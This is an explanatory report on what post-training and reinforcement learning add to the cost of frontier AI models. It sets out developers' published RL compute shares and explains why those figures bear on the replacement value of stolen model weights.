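# Post-training and reinforcement learning in the cost of frontier AI models, and what stolen weights are worth

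## What post-training is and which costs belong to it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its abilities depend on its weights (also known as parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train the most capable models, called frontier models, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model follow instructions, reason and act. Most of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing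 code, and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as things RL teaches.

Pretraining and post-training both cost money, and the resulting weights fit in a file that someone can copy. To work out whether the spending on post-training makes the weights worth more to a thief, and by how much, we need to estimate what post-training cost the developer and what the thief would otherwise have had to pay for the same capability.

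### The stages in order

Few developers describe their whole process. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does so in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers every stage of developing a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These models are small by frontier standards, but the order of work is typical.

Pretraining uses more text than any other stage of training. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The developer pays mainly for chips, and also for the people and machines that collect, clean and deduplicate the text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently and holds a lot of knowledge but has had little training in carrying out requests.

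Developers then usually continue next-token training on a smaller, better selected body of text. This stage is called continued pretraining, or mid-training by many developers. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it began with 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, in two parallel runs that the team then merged. Another 100 billion tokens followed, including many long documents, so that the model could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The costs are of the same kinds as in pretraining, plus the cost of running other models to write synthetic text. The result is still a base model, but it is better prepared for the stages that follow.

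There is no agreement on exactly where mid-training starts and stops. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, found that developers use the term for adding multilingual and long-context data, for a controlled shift in the data mix, and for a final phase with a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a middle phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Tu and colleagues distinguish mid-training from "continued pre-training", which they define as training an existing model on a new domain without taking care to preserve its general skills. For cost accounting, the two can share a name because both are next-token training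 after the main run.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, each a request with a good answer. Many of the examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 were synthetic and included a long written-out train of thought. The developer pays people to write the examples, or pays for the chips that run a stronger model to generate them. The training itself is short and produces a model that answers in the right form.

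The next stage uses preference data, which are judgments about which of two or more answers is better. In the classic version, the developer uses these judgments to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers as the judges would. RL then trains the main model to give answers that score well. The Olmo team took a common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the pairs of compared answers and needs no reward model. The comparisons are the distinctive expense of this stage, which produces a model whose answers suit people better.

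RL on tasks with checkable answers differs in that a program can do the scoring, by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts one question several times, sometimes hundreds of times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. Each rollout gets a score, and the update makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work is therefore generating text. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating rollouts, updating the weights, and running any model that does the scoring.

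A small RL dataset is weak evidence that the data cost little. Patel and AJ cite one RL stage of Alibaba's Qwen models that used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs. Those pairs had to be new to the model, spread over many subfields, and hard but not beyond its ability, and finding them took extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model. Some developers also hire people with doctorates to write questions and the rubrics that another model uses to grade answers no program can check.

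The last stage is RL on long tasks with tools, which produces an agent, a model that can work through a job of many steps. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model this way, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the tasks. The model gets a codebase, an isolated container for running code, and a request. It then reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web in a series of steps, and the reward depends on whether the resulting code is correct, concise and well engineered. The task, the software around it and the scoring method together make up an RL environment. Someone has to build each environment and keep it running. According to Patel and AJ, environments run mostly on ordinary servers without AI chips. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so a longer training run needs more tasks.

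Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at many points along this path. The path also branches. The Olmo 3 team turned one base model into a reasoning model, a quicker model for chat and, at the smaller size, a set of models with RL applied directly to the base.

### History: a small last step until late 2024

Before late 2024, post-training mostly meant SFT and preference training, a short stage after a long pretraining run. That changed with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one, and according to Patel and AJ, the company made it by applying RL to its existing GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier RL, reasoning tokens and more computing at the time of use arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to say which produced the faster progress that followed.

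As late as June 2025, Patel and AJ described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining, and asked what kept it from being as large.

Post-training still seems to have had a large effect on capability. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict unseen text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The curve may have flaws, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. It also tracks only capability, so it doesn't show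 what post-training cost.

### What a weights file holds

A checkpoint is stored as a set of very large tables of numbers. It is enough to run the model when combined with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a short description of the network's layout. Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The file does not include anything that went into producing those numbers: the pretraining text, the worked examples, the preference data, the RL environments, the reward models, the training code and the records of what failed. Ettinger and colleagues had to publish such materials separately, with a dataset for each stage and different software for pretraining and post-training. Most developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, publish only the final checkpoint. Alibaba, for example, did not release the base model for Qwen 3 32B.

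Someone who steals a post-trained checkpoint therefore gets the benefit of all the environments and expert work used to train it, and can use the model immediately, but does not get the means to repeat post-training on a newer base model. Stealing a base model saves the cost of pretraining, but the thief still has to find data and environments for post-training.

The right measure of the gain is replacement cost, the least a given actor would have to spend to reach the same capability without the stolen checkpoint. This can be less than the developer spent, because the thief may have a cheaper route, above all distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model with half its cost in post-training is therefore not necessarily worth twice as much to a thief as its base model. Even heavy spending on post-training can add little to what a theft is worth if others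 can copy the result cheaply.

### The post-training share, and how it moves

The post-training share is post-training cost divided by the sum of pretraining and post-training cost. Its value depends on the unit and on where the analyst draws the line between the two stages.

FLOP are single arithmetic operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives formulas for counting them. Continued pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while RL, in the paper's experimental setting, takes 10 per parameter for each token of each rollout. Presumably two of those 10 are for generating the token, six for learning from it, and two for running a frozen copy of the model that keeps the training from drifting. RL on a thousand problems, with six rollouts of 2,048 tokens per problem, therefore takes as many FLOP as continued pretraining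 on about 20 million tokens.

GPU-hours, the time that the chips are occupied, give RL more weight, because chips generating text usually run further below their peak speed. Dollars add what neither count includes, such as experts' pay and the servers that host environments. Some invented figures show how far apart the answers can be:

- Pretraining takes 100 units of FLOP and post-training 20. The share is 17 per cent.
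- The chips work half as fast in post-training, so its 20 units take as much chip time as 40 units of pretraining. The share in GPU-hours is 29 per cent.
- Experts and environments cost as much as another 30 units of chip time, while the pretraining text was free. The share in dollars is 41 per cent.

The line between stages matters as well, and here Olmo 3 supplies real figures. Ettinger and colleagues had a cluster of 1,024 GPUs for about 56 days, which they price at $2.75 million. The base model took 47 of those days, including about two and a half for continued pretraining, and post-training took the other nine. The team later continued its best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, the possible shares are these:

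| What counts as post-training | Post-training cost | Total cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO and the first RL run | $0.44 million | $2.75 million | 16% |
| The same, plus continued pretraining | $0.57 million | $2.75 million | 21% |
| SFT, DPO and RL with the 21-day continuation | $0.67 million | $2.98 million | 22% |
| The same, plus continued pretraining | $0.79 million | $2.98 million | 27% |

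Counting continued pretraining as post-training raises post-training's share of the cost by four or five percentage points, though the work and the total cost stay the same. The increase would be larger with a longer mid-training phase.

Researchers draw the line between the base model and post-training in different places. Ettinger and colleagues count mid-training as part of the base model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) subtracts pretraining compute from its comparisons and groups mid-training with RL. Cursor, by contrast, counts even a short SFT phase as continued pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses an RL share, which is RL compute divided by total compute and is narrower than a post-training share. Some post-training work also moves into mid-training. The Olmo team put instructions and thinking traces into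 its mid-training data, and Tu and colleagues cite evidence that even 1 per cent of instruction data at that stage greatly reduces the fine-tuning needed later.

Post-training costs also include experiments. For SFT, the Olmo team ran four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The sweep took 36,864 GPU-hours, compared with 9,216 for a single run. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to try several settings for each stage because the theory of post-training, and of RL in particular, is less developed. An estimate based only on final runs would miss most of this compute. Even the 56 days exclude the team's work developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

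The table also includes the cost of the whole cluster, busy or idle. Counting only the GPUs in use lowers post-training's share for the first reasoning model from 16 per cent to about 6, if the first RL run used 224 GPUs, as its continuation did, and the DPO sweep had four jobs, like the SFT sweep. Under those assumptions, post-training used roughly 2,850 GPU-days, excluding separate evaluation, and the base model used about 43,300.

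Cursor's case also raises the question of whose pretraining to count. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor did not pay for that pretraining run, so nearly all of its own training cost came afterward. The full cost of producing the weights would also include what Moonshot spent.

A statement about post-training cost is therefore usable only if it specifies a unit and which costs it includes. Wilhelm asks researchers to report total FLOP and how they divided it among model size, rollouts, learning and feedback. Commercial developers often disclose far less. In its October 2026 model summaries, Anthropic (2026) writes that its current Claude models underwent "substantial post-training", which could describe almost any row of the table.

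## Reading what developers say about reinforcement learning compute

Developers of frontier models seldom publish what they spent on RL. They usually publish a comparison, such as a multiple of the previous model's RL or a fraction of pretraining. An analyst has to identify what the developer compared RL with, in what unit, and which costs it included.

Many developers compare post-training with pretraining alone, whereas a post-training share is measured against both stages together. If post-training costs r times as much as pretraining, its share is r / (1 + r). Post-training that costs 10 per cent as much as pretraining therefore makes up 9 per cent of the total, and post-training that costs the same as pretraining makes up 50 per cent. The two measures are close when r is small, but a share of 85 per cent means the developer spent almost six times as much on post-training as on pretraining.

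### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek has given one of the clearest figures. In January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 together with R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by applying RL to the DeepSeek-V3 base model without SFT first. DeepSeek later said that the RL for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. That was 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute, which implies that pretraining took about 2.67 million GPU-hours and that post-training made up 3.6 per cent of the combined total.

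This comparison is unusually clean because both figures are in hours and come from a single developer. But it covers only one run and leaves out failed attempts, the work of preparing the problems, and the separate fine-tuning and RL that produced R1 itself.

Outsiders had to estimate DeepSeek's RL compute until the company published a figure. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI relied on an estimate by Ege Erdil that R1's RL took about 6e23 FLOP (a 6 followed by 23 zeros), generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. That would be about 20 per cent of the cost of pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 GPU-hours, five times what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, so their figures needn't match, but a gap this wide suggests the estimate was several times too high.

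### OpenAI's tenfold rise and the forecast built on it

OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, four months after o1. At the launch it showed a graph of accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured.

Epoch AI concluded that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute. The graph includes an early version of o1 with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and that version scored around 25 per cent on AIME. A model with so little total training, including pretraining, would probably score close to zero. If this reading is right, the claim compares o3's RL compute with o1's, for which Epoch had no figure, so it shows how fast RL compute grew but not what share of training compute it made up.

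Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay that every company was still spending little on RL. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI could not tell whether the two small figures described real training runs, but it inferred that no reasoning model had yet come near 1e26 FLOP of RL, which would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

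The largest training runs of the time used more than 1e26 FLOP in total, and total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with that frontier within about a year, probably by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total compute, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, or that a persistent overhead of experiments might hold RL back.

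The forecast does not depend much on the shaky estimate for R1. With tenfold growth every few months, a sixfold error in the starting point shifts the date by only a few months. If o1 used as much RL compute as Erdil estimated for R1, o3 used about 6e24 FLOP, and growth at Epoch's pace would close the gap with a moving frontier in four to eight months. R1-Zero's reported GPU-hours come to about 1e23 FLOP if the chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed. If o1 used that much instead, closing the gap would take seven to thirteen months.

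### Nvidia and Microsoft: small shares with help from other models

Nvidia said the RL stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters, took 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI converted this to roughly 1e23 FLOP. Nvidia had built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4e25 FLOP to pretrain, so the RL stage used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

Nvidia's RL run used 40 per cent more GPU-hours than DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, but its share of pretraining compute was several times smaller because Meta's base model took so much more compute to train. The same run would have been about 5 per cent of the 2.67 million GPU-hours used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

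Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is an even more extreme case. Its RL consisted of 90 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that an attempt averaged about 10,000 tokens. That gives around 460 million tokens in all and less than 1e20 FLOP, which is under 0.01 per cent of pretraining compute.

Both models scored impressively on benchmarks, but both benefited from other developers' RL, which these numbers leave out. Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already paid for the RL that made those two models good at reasoning. A very low figure for RL can therefore mean that the developer got much of the benefit from another developer's RL.

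### Grok 4: as much as pretraining, in some unit

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, a month after Patel and AJ had described spending on RL as generally small. The opening slide of the launch suggested that RL had used as much compute as pretraining, but it was unclear whether "compute" meant FLOP or GPU time.

Chips do less arithmetic per second in RL than in pretraining, because a model writes its rollouts one token at a time but can process whole passages at once when it learns from existing text. Prices give a rough idea of the difference. xAI charged $15 per million tokens that Grok 4 wrote and $3 per million that it read. If that ratio reflects how much chip time each FLOP takes, RL would use a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining in the same GPU time. Grok 4's post-training share would then be 50 per cent in GPU-hours but 17 per cent in FLOP. If pretraining took about 3e26 FLOP, which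 is a plausible outside estimate, RL would have taken about 6e25.

GPU time is a more believable reading than FLOP. Suppose pretraining occupied 100,000 chips for three months. If RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's arithmetic speed, the same number of FLOP would take 15 months on those chips, or seven and a half months on 200,000, but Grok 4 came out only about five months after Grok 3.

xAI also said that it had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as The Information reported. Here the denominator is an earlier model's RL, so the same words could describe a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent of pretraining. Because xAI presented the pretraining of Grok 3 and Grok 4 as equal, though, the two claims can be combined. They imply that Grok 3's RL was about a tenth of its pretraining. Neither claim covers the cost of writing tasks, paying experts or running experiments.

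### DeepSeek-V3.2: at least a tenth

DeepSeek argued in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) that developers of open models were using too little compute for post-training. It described its own post-training compute budget as "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", which is at least 9 per cent of the two combined. This is a minimum, so the true figure could be 11 per cent of the pretraining cost or 30 per cent.

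The unit is unclear because DeepSeek compares a compute budget with a cost. The ratio would be the same in GPU-hours and rental dollars if both stages ran on the same kind of chip at the same price. It would probably be lower in FLOP, for the same reason as with Grok 4.

It is also unclear whether the denominator, "pre-training cost", includes an intermediate training step. DeepSeek started from the base checkpoint of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, and first trained it on about 944 billion more tokens so that it could process long texts with less compute. It calls this step continued pretraining and lists it separately from post-training. DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the step added about 6 per cent more tokens. Counting it as post-training would raise the minimum share from about 9 to about 14 per cent.

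The numerator is also uncertain because of how DeepSeek organized its RL. It used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models from the same base checkpoint, covering mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further RL steps. A budget that counted only the final model's training would miss most of these runs. DeepSeek also built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, and a compute ratio would exclude the work of designing them.

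If the denominator is V3's original pretraining, DeepSeek used at least 267,000 GPU-hours for V3.2's post-training, more than two and a half times the 100,000 it used for R1-Zero's RL a year earlier.

### Cursor's Composer models: most of the compute

The highest shares come from Cursor, which builds coding models on top of other developers' work. In February 2026 it said it had used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. That puts post-training above 50 per cent of the combined compute, though Cursor did not specify the unit. The absolute amount cannot be worked out from this comparison alone, because it depends on how much compute went into pretraining the base model.

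Composer 2 followed in March. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that after users spotted references to its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Dataconomy quotes him as referring to "the compute spent on the final model".

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) gives the same remark as a quarter of "the pretraining". That different claim would mean Cursor had done three times as much pretraining as Moonshot, and it would give no information about RL. Robinson's own wording is the one to use.

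On that wording, Cursor's own training accounts for about 75 per cent of the total, but not all of this was post-training. In congratulating Cursor, Moonshot mentioned both continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Cursor's technical report, most of the continued pretraining used text that was largely code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000. If continued pretraining is counted as pretraining, 75 per cent is an upper limit on the post-training share.

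Cursor's product page *Composer* attributes 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May, to "additional training and RL", so the figure is not for RL alone. A chart beside it has separate entries for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the software used for continued pretraining on this model, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes more pretraining on code followed by RL. The 85 per cent therefore almost certainly includes continued pretraining.

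How much this matters depends on how Cursor divided its own compute between continued pretraining and post-training, which its figure doesn't show. If continued pretraining took a third of Cursor's compute, post-training would be 57 per cent of the total. If it took half, post-training would be 43 per cent, and pretraining, including continued pretraining, would still be the larger part.

The two Composer figures are comparable because both models started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. If the compute behind that checkpoint is one unit, Cursor added about 3 units for Composer 2, where the base accounts for about a quarter of the total, and about 5.7 units for Composer 2.5, where it accounts for 15 per cent. Cursor's own training compute therefore almost doubled in about two months, assuming that it counted the same things both times and that "about a quarter" is close. Cursor used 25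 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to compute.

Cursor also runs RL on its live product. It serves a checkpoint to customers, uses their interactions as reward signals and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. Customers' requests produce the rollouts, so a company could reasonably book much of the compute as the cost of serving users. The published percentages don't show where Cursor books it.

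### Why a specialist can report a higher share

Two firms can do the same amount of RL and report very different shares of training compute. Suppose each uses 1e25 FLOP for post-training. One starts from an open base that took 3e24 FLOP to pretrain, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, so post-training is 77 per cent of the model's training compute. The other pretrains its own base with 1e26 FLOP, so the share is 9 per cent.

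Cursor is much closer to the first firm. It wanted a model that was good at code and cheap to run, and it writes that it considered inference performance when choosing a base. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so a token takes about a thirteenth of the arithmetic it would take in Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. This reduces the compute needed for rollouts. It also reduced Moonshot's pretraining compute, which is the denominator in Cursor's claims.

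Because the base was already paid for, Cursor could spend its training budget on code, tools and RL. A laboratory that builds its own base has to split its budget. It also needs a model good at much more than programming, so a large pretraining run is more worthwhile.

However, starting from another developer's base model isn't enough to produce a high RL share. Nvidia started from Meta's, and its RL used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining because Meta's pretraining run was so large.

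Large laboratories can also reuse a base model, as OpenAI did when it made o1 from GPT-4o. Suppose a developer spends 100 on pretraining and makes two models from the result, spending 20 on post-training for each. Post-training is 17 per cent of the cost of one model if all the pretraining is charged to it, but 29 per cent of the cost of the two models together. A percentage for a single release can therefore understate how much of a laboratory's budget goes to post-training.

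Publicity probably plays some part too. Robinson gave the figure of a quarter while Cursor was being criticized for not mentioning Kimi at launch, and a large figure for Cursor's own training helped answer that criticism. This may help explain why Cursor published a share at all, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

Cursor's next model could test this explanation. Cursor is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times all the compute behind Composer 2.5, including Kimi's part, Cursor would need to use ten times as much compute after the initial pretraining run to keep that later training at 85 per cent of the total. If it used the same amount as before, the share would fall to 8.5 per cent.

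### Anthropic's limit of 1e26 FLOP

Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit instead of a ratio. In December 2026, when Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss curve, Anthropic also said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 1e26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan's article. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same on X, adding that many of the models had used much less and that some of those under the limit had advanced the frontier.

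These reports don't make clear whether the 1e26 total includes RL. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified on X that it includes post-training and RL, and links to a reply from McCandlish's account. 机器之心 describes the figure as compute for a single training run. It also reports Kaplan's remark that compute still matters a great deal because experiments, synthetic data and RL need huge amounts of it, which could be taken to mean that RL comes on top of the 1e26.

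This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and RL toward it. A statement about that threshold would naturally use the same total, so RL is probably included.

The limit means that RL for most of these models took less than 1e26 FLOP, but it doesn't show what share of training compute went to RL. A model with 9e25 FLOP of pretraining and 5e24 of RL would satisfy it, and so would a model with those amounts reversed.

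The word "most" means that the largest models could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Fable having used more, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models started with about 3e26 FLOP of pretraining in a low-precision number format. After the disclosure, Nesov considered a figure about a quarter of that. As with R1, the outside estimate seems to have been several times too high.

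The statement also leaves out the three internal models that Anthropic had not released, the cost of experiments, and the training of any larger model that taught a smaller one. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger model's outputs. If so, its own FLOP count would leave out much of the compute used to produce it.

Anthropic has a policy interest here. According to 机器之心, it has been calling since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to 1e25 FLOP, and it argues that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. Still, the new figure is consistent with an older one. Willison quotes the professor Ethan Mollick, who reports hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger, but almost two years later most of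 its new ones were still below 1e26 FLOP.

### How Epoch AI's forecast turned out

Epoch AI was right that RL would grow very quickly, and for xAI it was roughly right about the timing. When Grok 4 came out, about two months after the forecast, RL had already caught up with frontier-scale pretraining if xAI was counting GPU time, or was less than another tenfold increase away if RL had a fifth of the FLOP. The tenfold increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4, over about five months, also matches the slow end of the growth rate Epoch AI assumed.

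The evidence from other developers is less favourable. By December 2025, DeepSeek had reached only an unspecified figure above 10 per cent of pretraining. A few months later, Cursor's post-training overtook the pretraining of its base, an open model. But that pretraining cost much less than the largest total training budgets in the industry, which Epoch AI was comparing with RL.

Anthropic's limit is a bigger problem for the forecast. If the largest training runs used more than 1e26 FLOP in May 2025 and grew fourfold a year, they would use roughly 9e26 by December 2026. A model trained with less than 1e26 in total cannot have had that much RL. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fell well short of the level in Epoch's forecast, though they could still have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI did not foresee that a leading developer could advance the frontier with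 training runs this small.

There is also no sign so far of the slowdown that Epoch AI thought might follow. The best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Better pretraining, data and algorithms could also have kept progress going, so this trend doesn't show that RL compute kept growing at the old rate.

The pressure on budgets seems to have spread beyond a few companies. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) said that complete frontier post-training was quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, and compared this with the state of pretraining at the start of 2023. This is a researcher's judgment and doesn't include a figure for post-training's share of compute, but it is consistent with the numbers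 from DeepSeek, xAI and Cursor.

For a laboratory that pretrains its own models, the best starting points are still DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9 per cent or more, and Grok 4, at about 17 per cent in FLOP or 50 per cent in GPU-hours. Composer's figures suit a firm that builds on a relatively cheap open base.

| Model and date | Claim | Unit | Denominator | Left out or unclear | Implied post-training share |
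|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 100,000 hours of RL, 3.75% of pretraining | H800 GPU-hours | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | Failed runs, data work, R1's own training | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Ten times as much as o1 | Compute, probably for RL | o1's RL | Absolute amounts | Unknown |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 140,000 hours of RL | H100 GPU-hours | None; Epoch AI compares it with Llama 3.1 405B | SFT and the teacher model's training | Under 1% for RL, in FLOP |
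| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL at pretraining scale | FLOP or GPU time, probably GPU time | Its own pretraining | People, tasks, experiments | 50% in GPU-hours, perhaps 17% in FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Post-training above 10% of pretraining | Compute budget against "cost" | Pretraining, perhaps with continued pretraining | Possibly the specialist models | At least 9% |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training above pretraining | Unspecified compute | Pretraining of its base model | Absolute amounts | Over 50% |
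| Composer 2, March 2026 | About a quarter from the base | Unspecified compute | All compute behind the final model | Split between continued pretraining and RL | At most about 75% |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% from Cursor's own training | Unspecified compute | All compute behind the final model | The same split; perhaps RL on live sessions | At most 85% |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 1e26, probably with RL included | FLOP | None | Experiments, teacher models, the largest models | Unknown |

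## Turning compute into GPU-hours and dollars

To convert FLOP into dollars, an analyst needs the price of chip time and an estimate of utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training job achieves. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, so a developer that uses equal FLOP in both stages usually spends more on RL.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), shows where the compute goes. The model makes a group of G attempts at a question, and each attempt receives a reward, r. The training software then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below the group's average. The update makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.

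The advantage of attempt i is:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

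An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict rewards, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares rollouts for the same question with each other, but it needs more rollouts per question. DeepSeek sampled 64 for each of about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the set would take 9.2 million rollouts.

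Many of those rollouts can contribute nothing to training. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the weights. With eight independent attempts, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time on a question that the model gets right half the time, 43 per cent of the time if its success rate is 90 per cent, and 92 per cent of the time if the rate is 99 per cent or 1 per cent. A question therefore becomes less useful for training as the model masters it. Groups of 64 would reduce the 92 per cent to 53 per cent, but would require eight times as many rollouts.

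*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages in nearly uniform groups. A correct answer gets an advantage of about 7.9 if it is the only one in a group of 64, compared with 1 if half the group is correct, so a single lucky guess can have a large effect.

Wasted rollouts raise the number of FLOP needed for a given improvement. They don't lower utilization, because the chips do as many operations per second on a useless attempt as on a useful one. A FLOP count that includes all rollouts already covers this waste.

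### Why chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL

Writing one token at a time is slow mainly because the chip is limited by how fast it can read weights from memory. In pretraining, a chip reads a weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, but in a rollout it has to read billions of weights for each new token and does only a little arithmetic with each.

Developers limit this waste by generating hundreds of rollouts together, so that each read of the weights serves them all. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) tested models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters on Huawei chips. When one copy of the model generated 256 rollouts at once, each advanced half as fast as a rollout generated alone, so total output was about 128 times higher. But each rollout also needs memory for its text so far, so fewer rollouts fit at once when they are long.

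The benefit of batching disappears near the end of a step, when only a few long rollouts are left. In one workload that Gholipour and colleagues tested, the median response was 77 tokens long, but the longest 1 per cent ran to about 2,700 or more. The median response took 5 seconds, while the slowest one in a sample step took 94. Copies of the model that finished earlier sat idle until the slowest response was done. Across all the workloads, copies were idle for 17 to 57 per cent of the rollout time.

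Better scheduling alone hardly helps. When the team simulated a scheduler that knew every response's length in advance, the step took almost exactly as long, because it could not end before the longest response did. The wait for the longest responses can be worse with bigger models and longer reasoning. *BatchGen* (2026) describes training DeepSeek-R1 on 16 Nvidia H20 chips, where the last eight or fewer rollouts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30 to 80 per cent of the rollout time.

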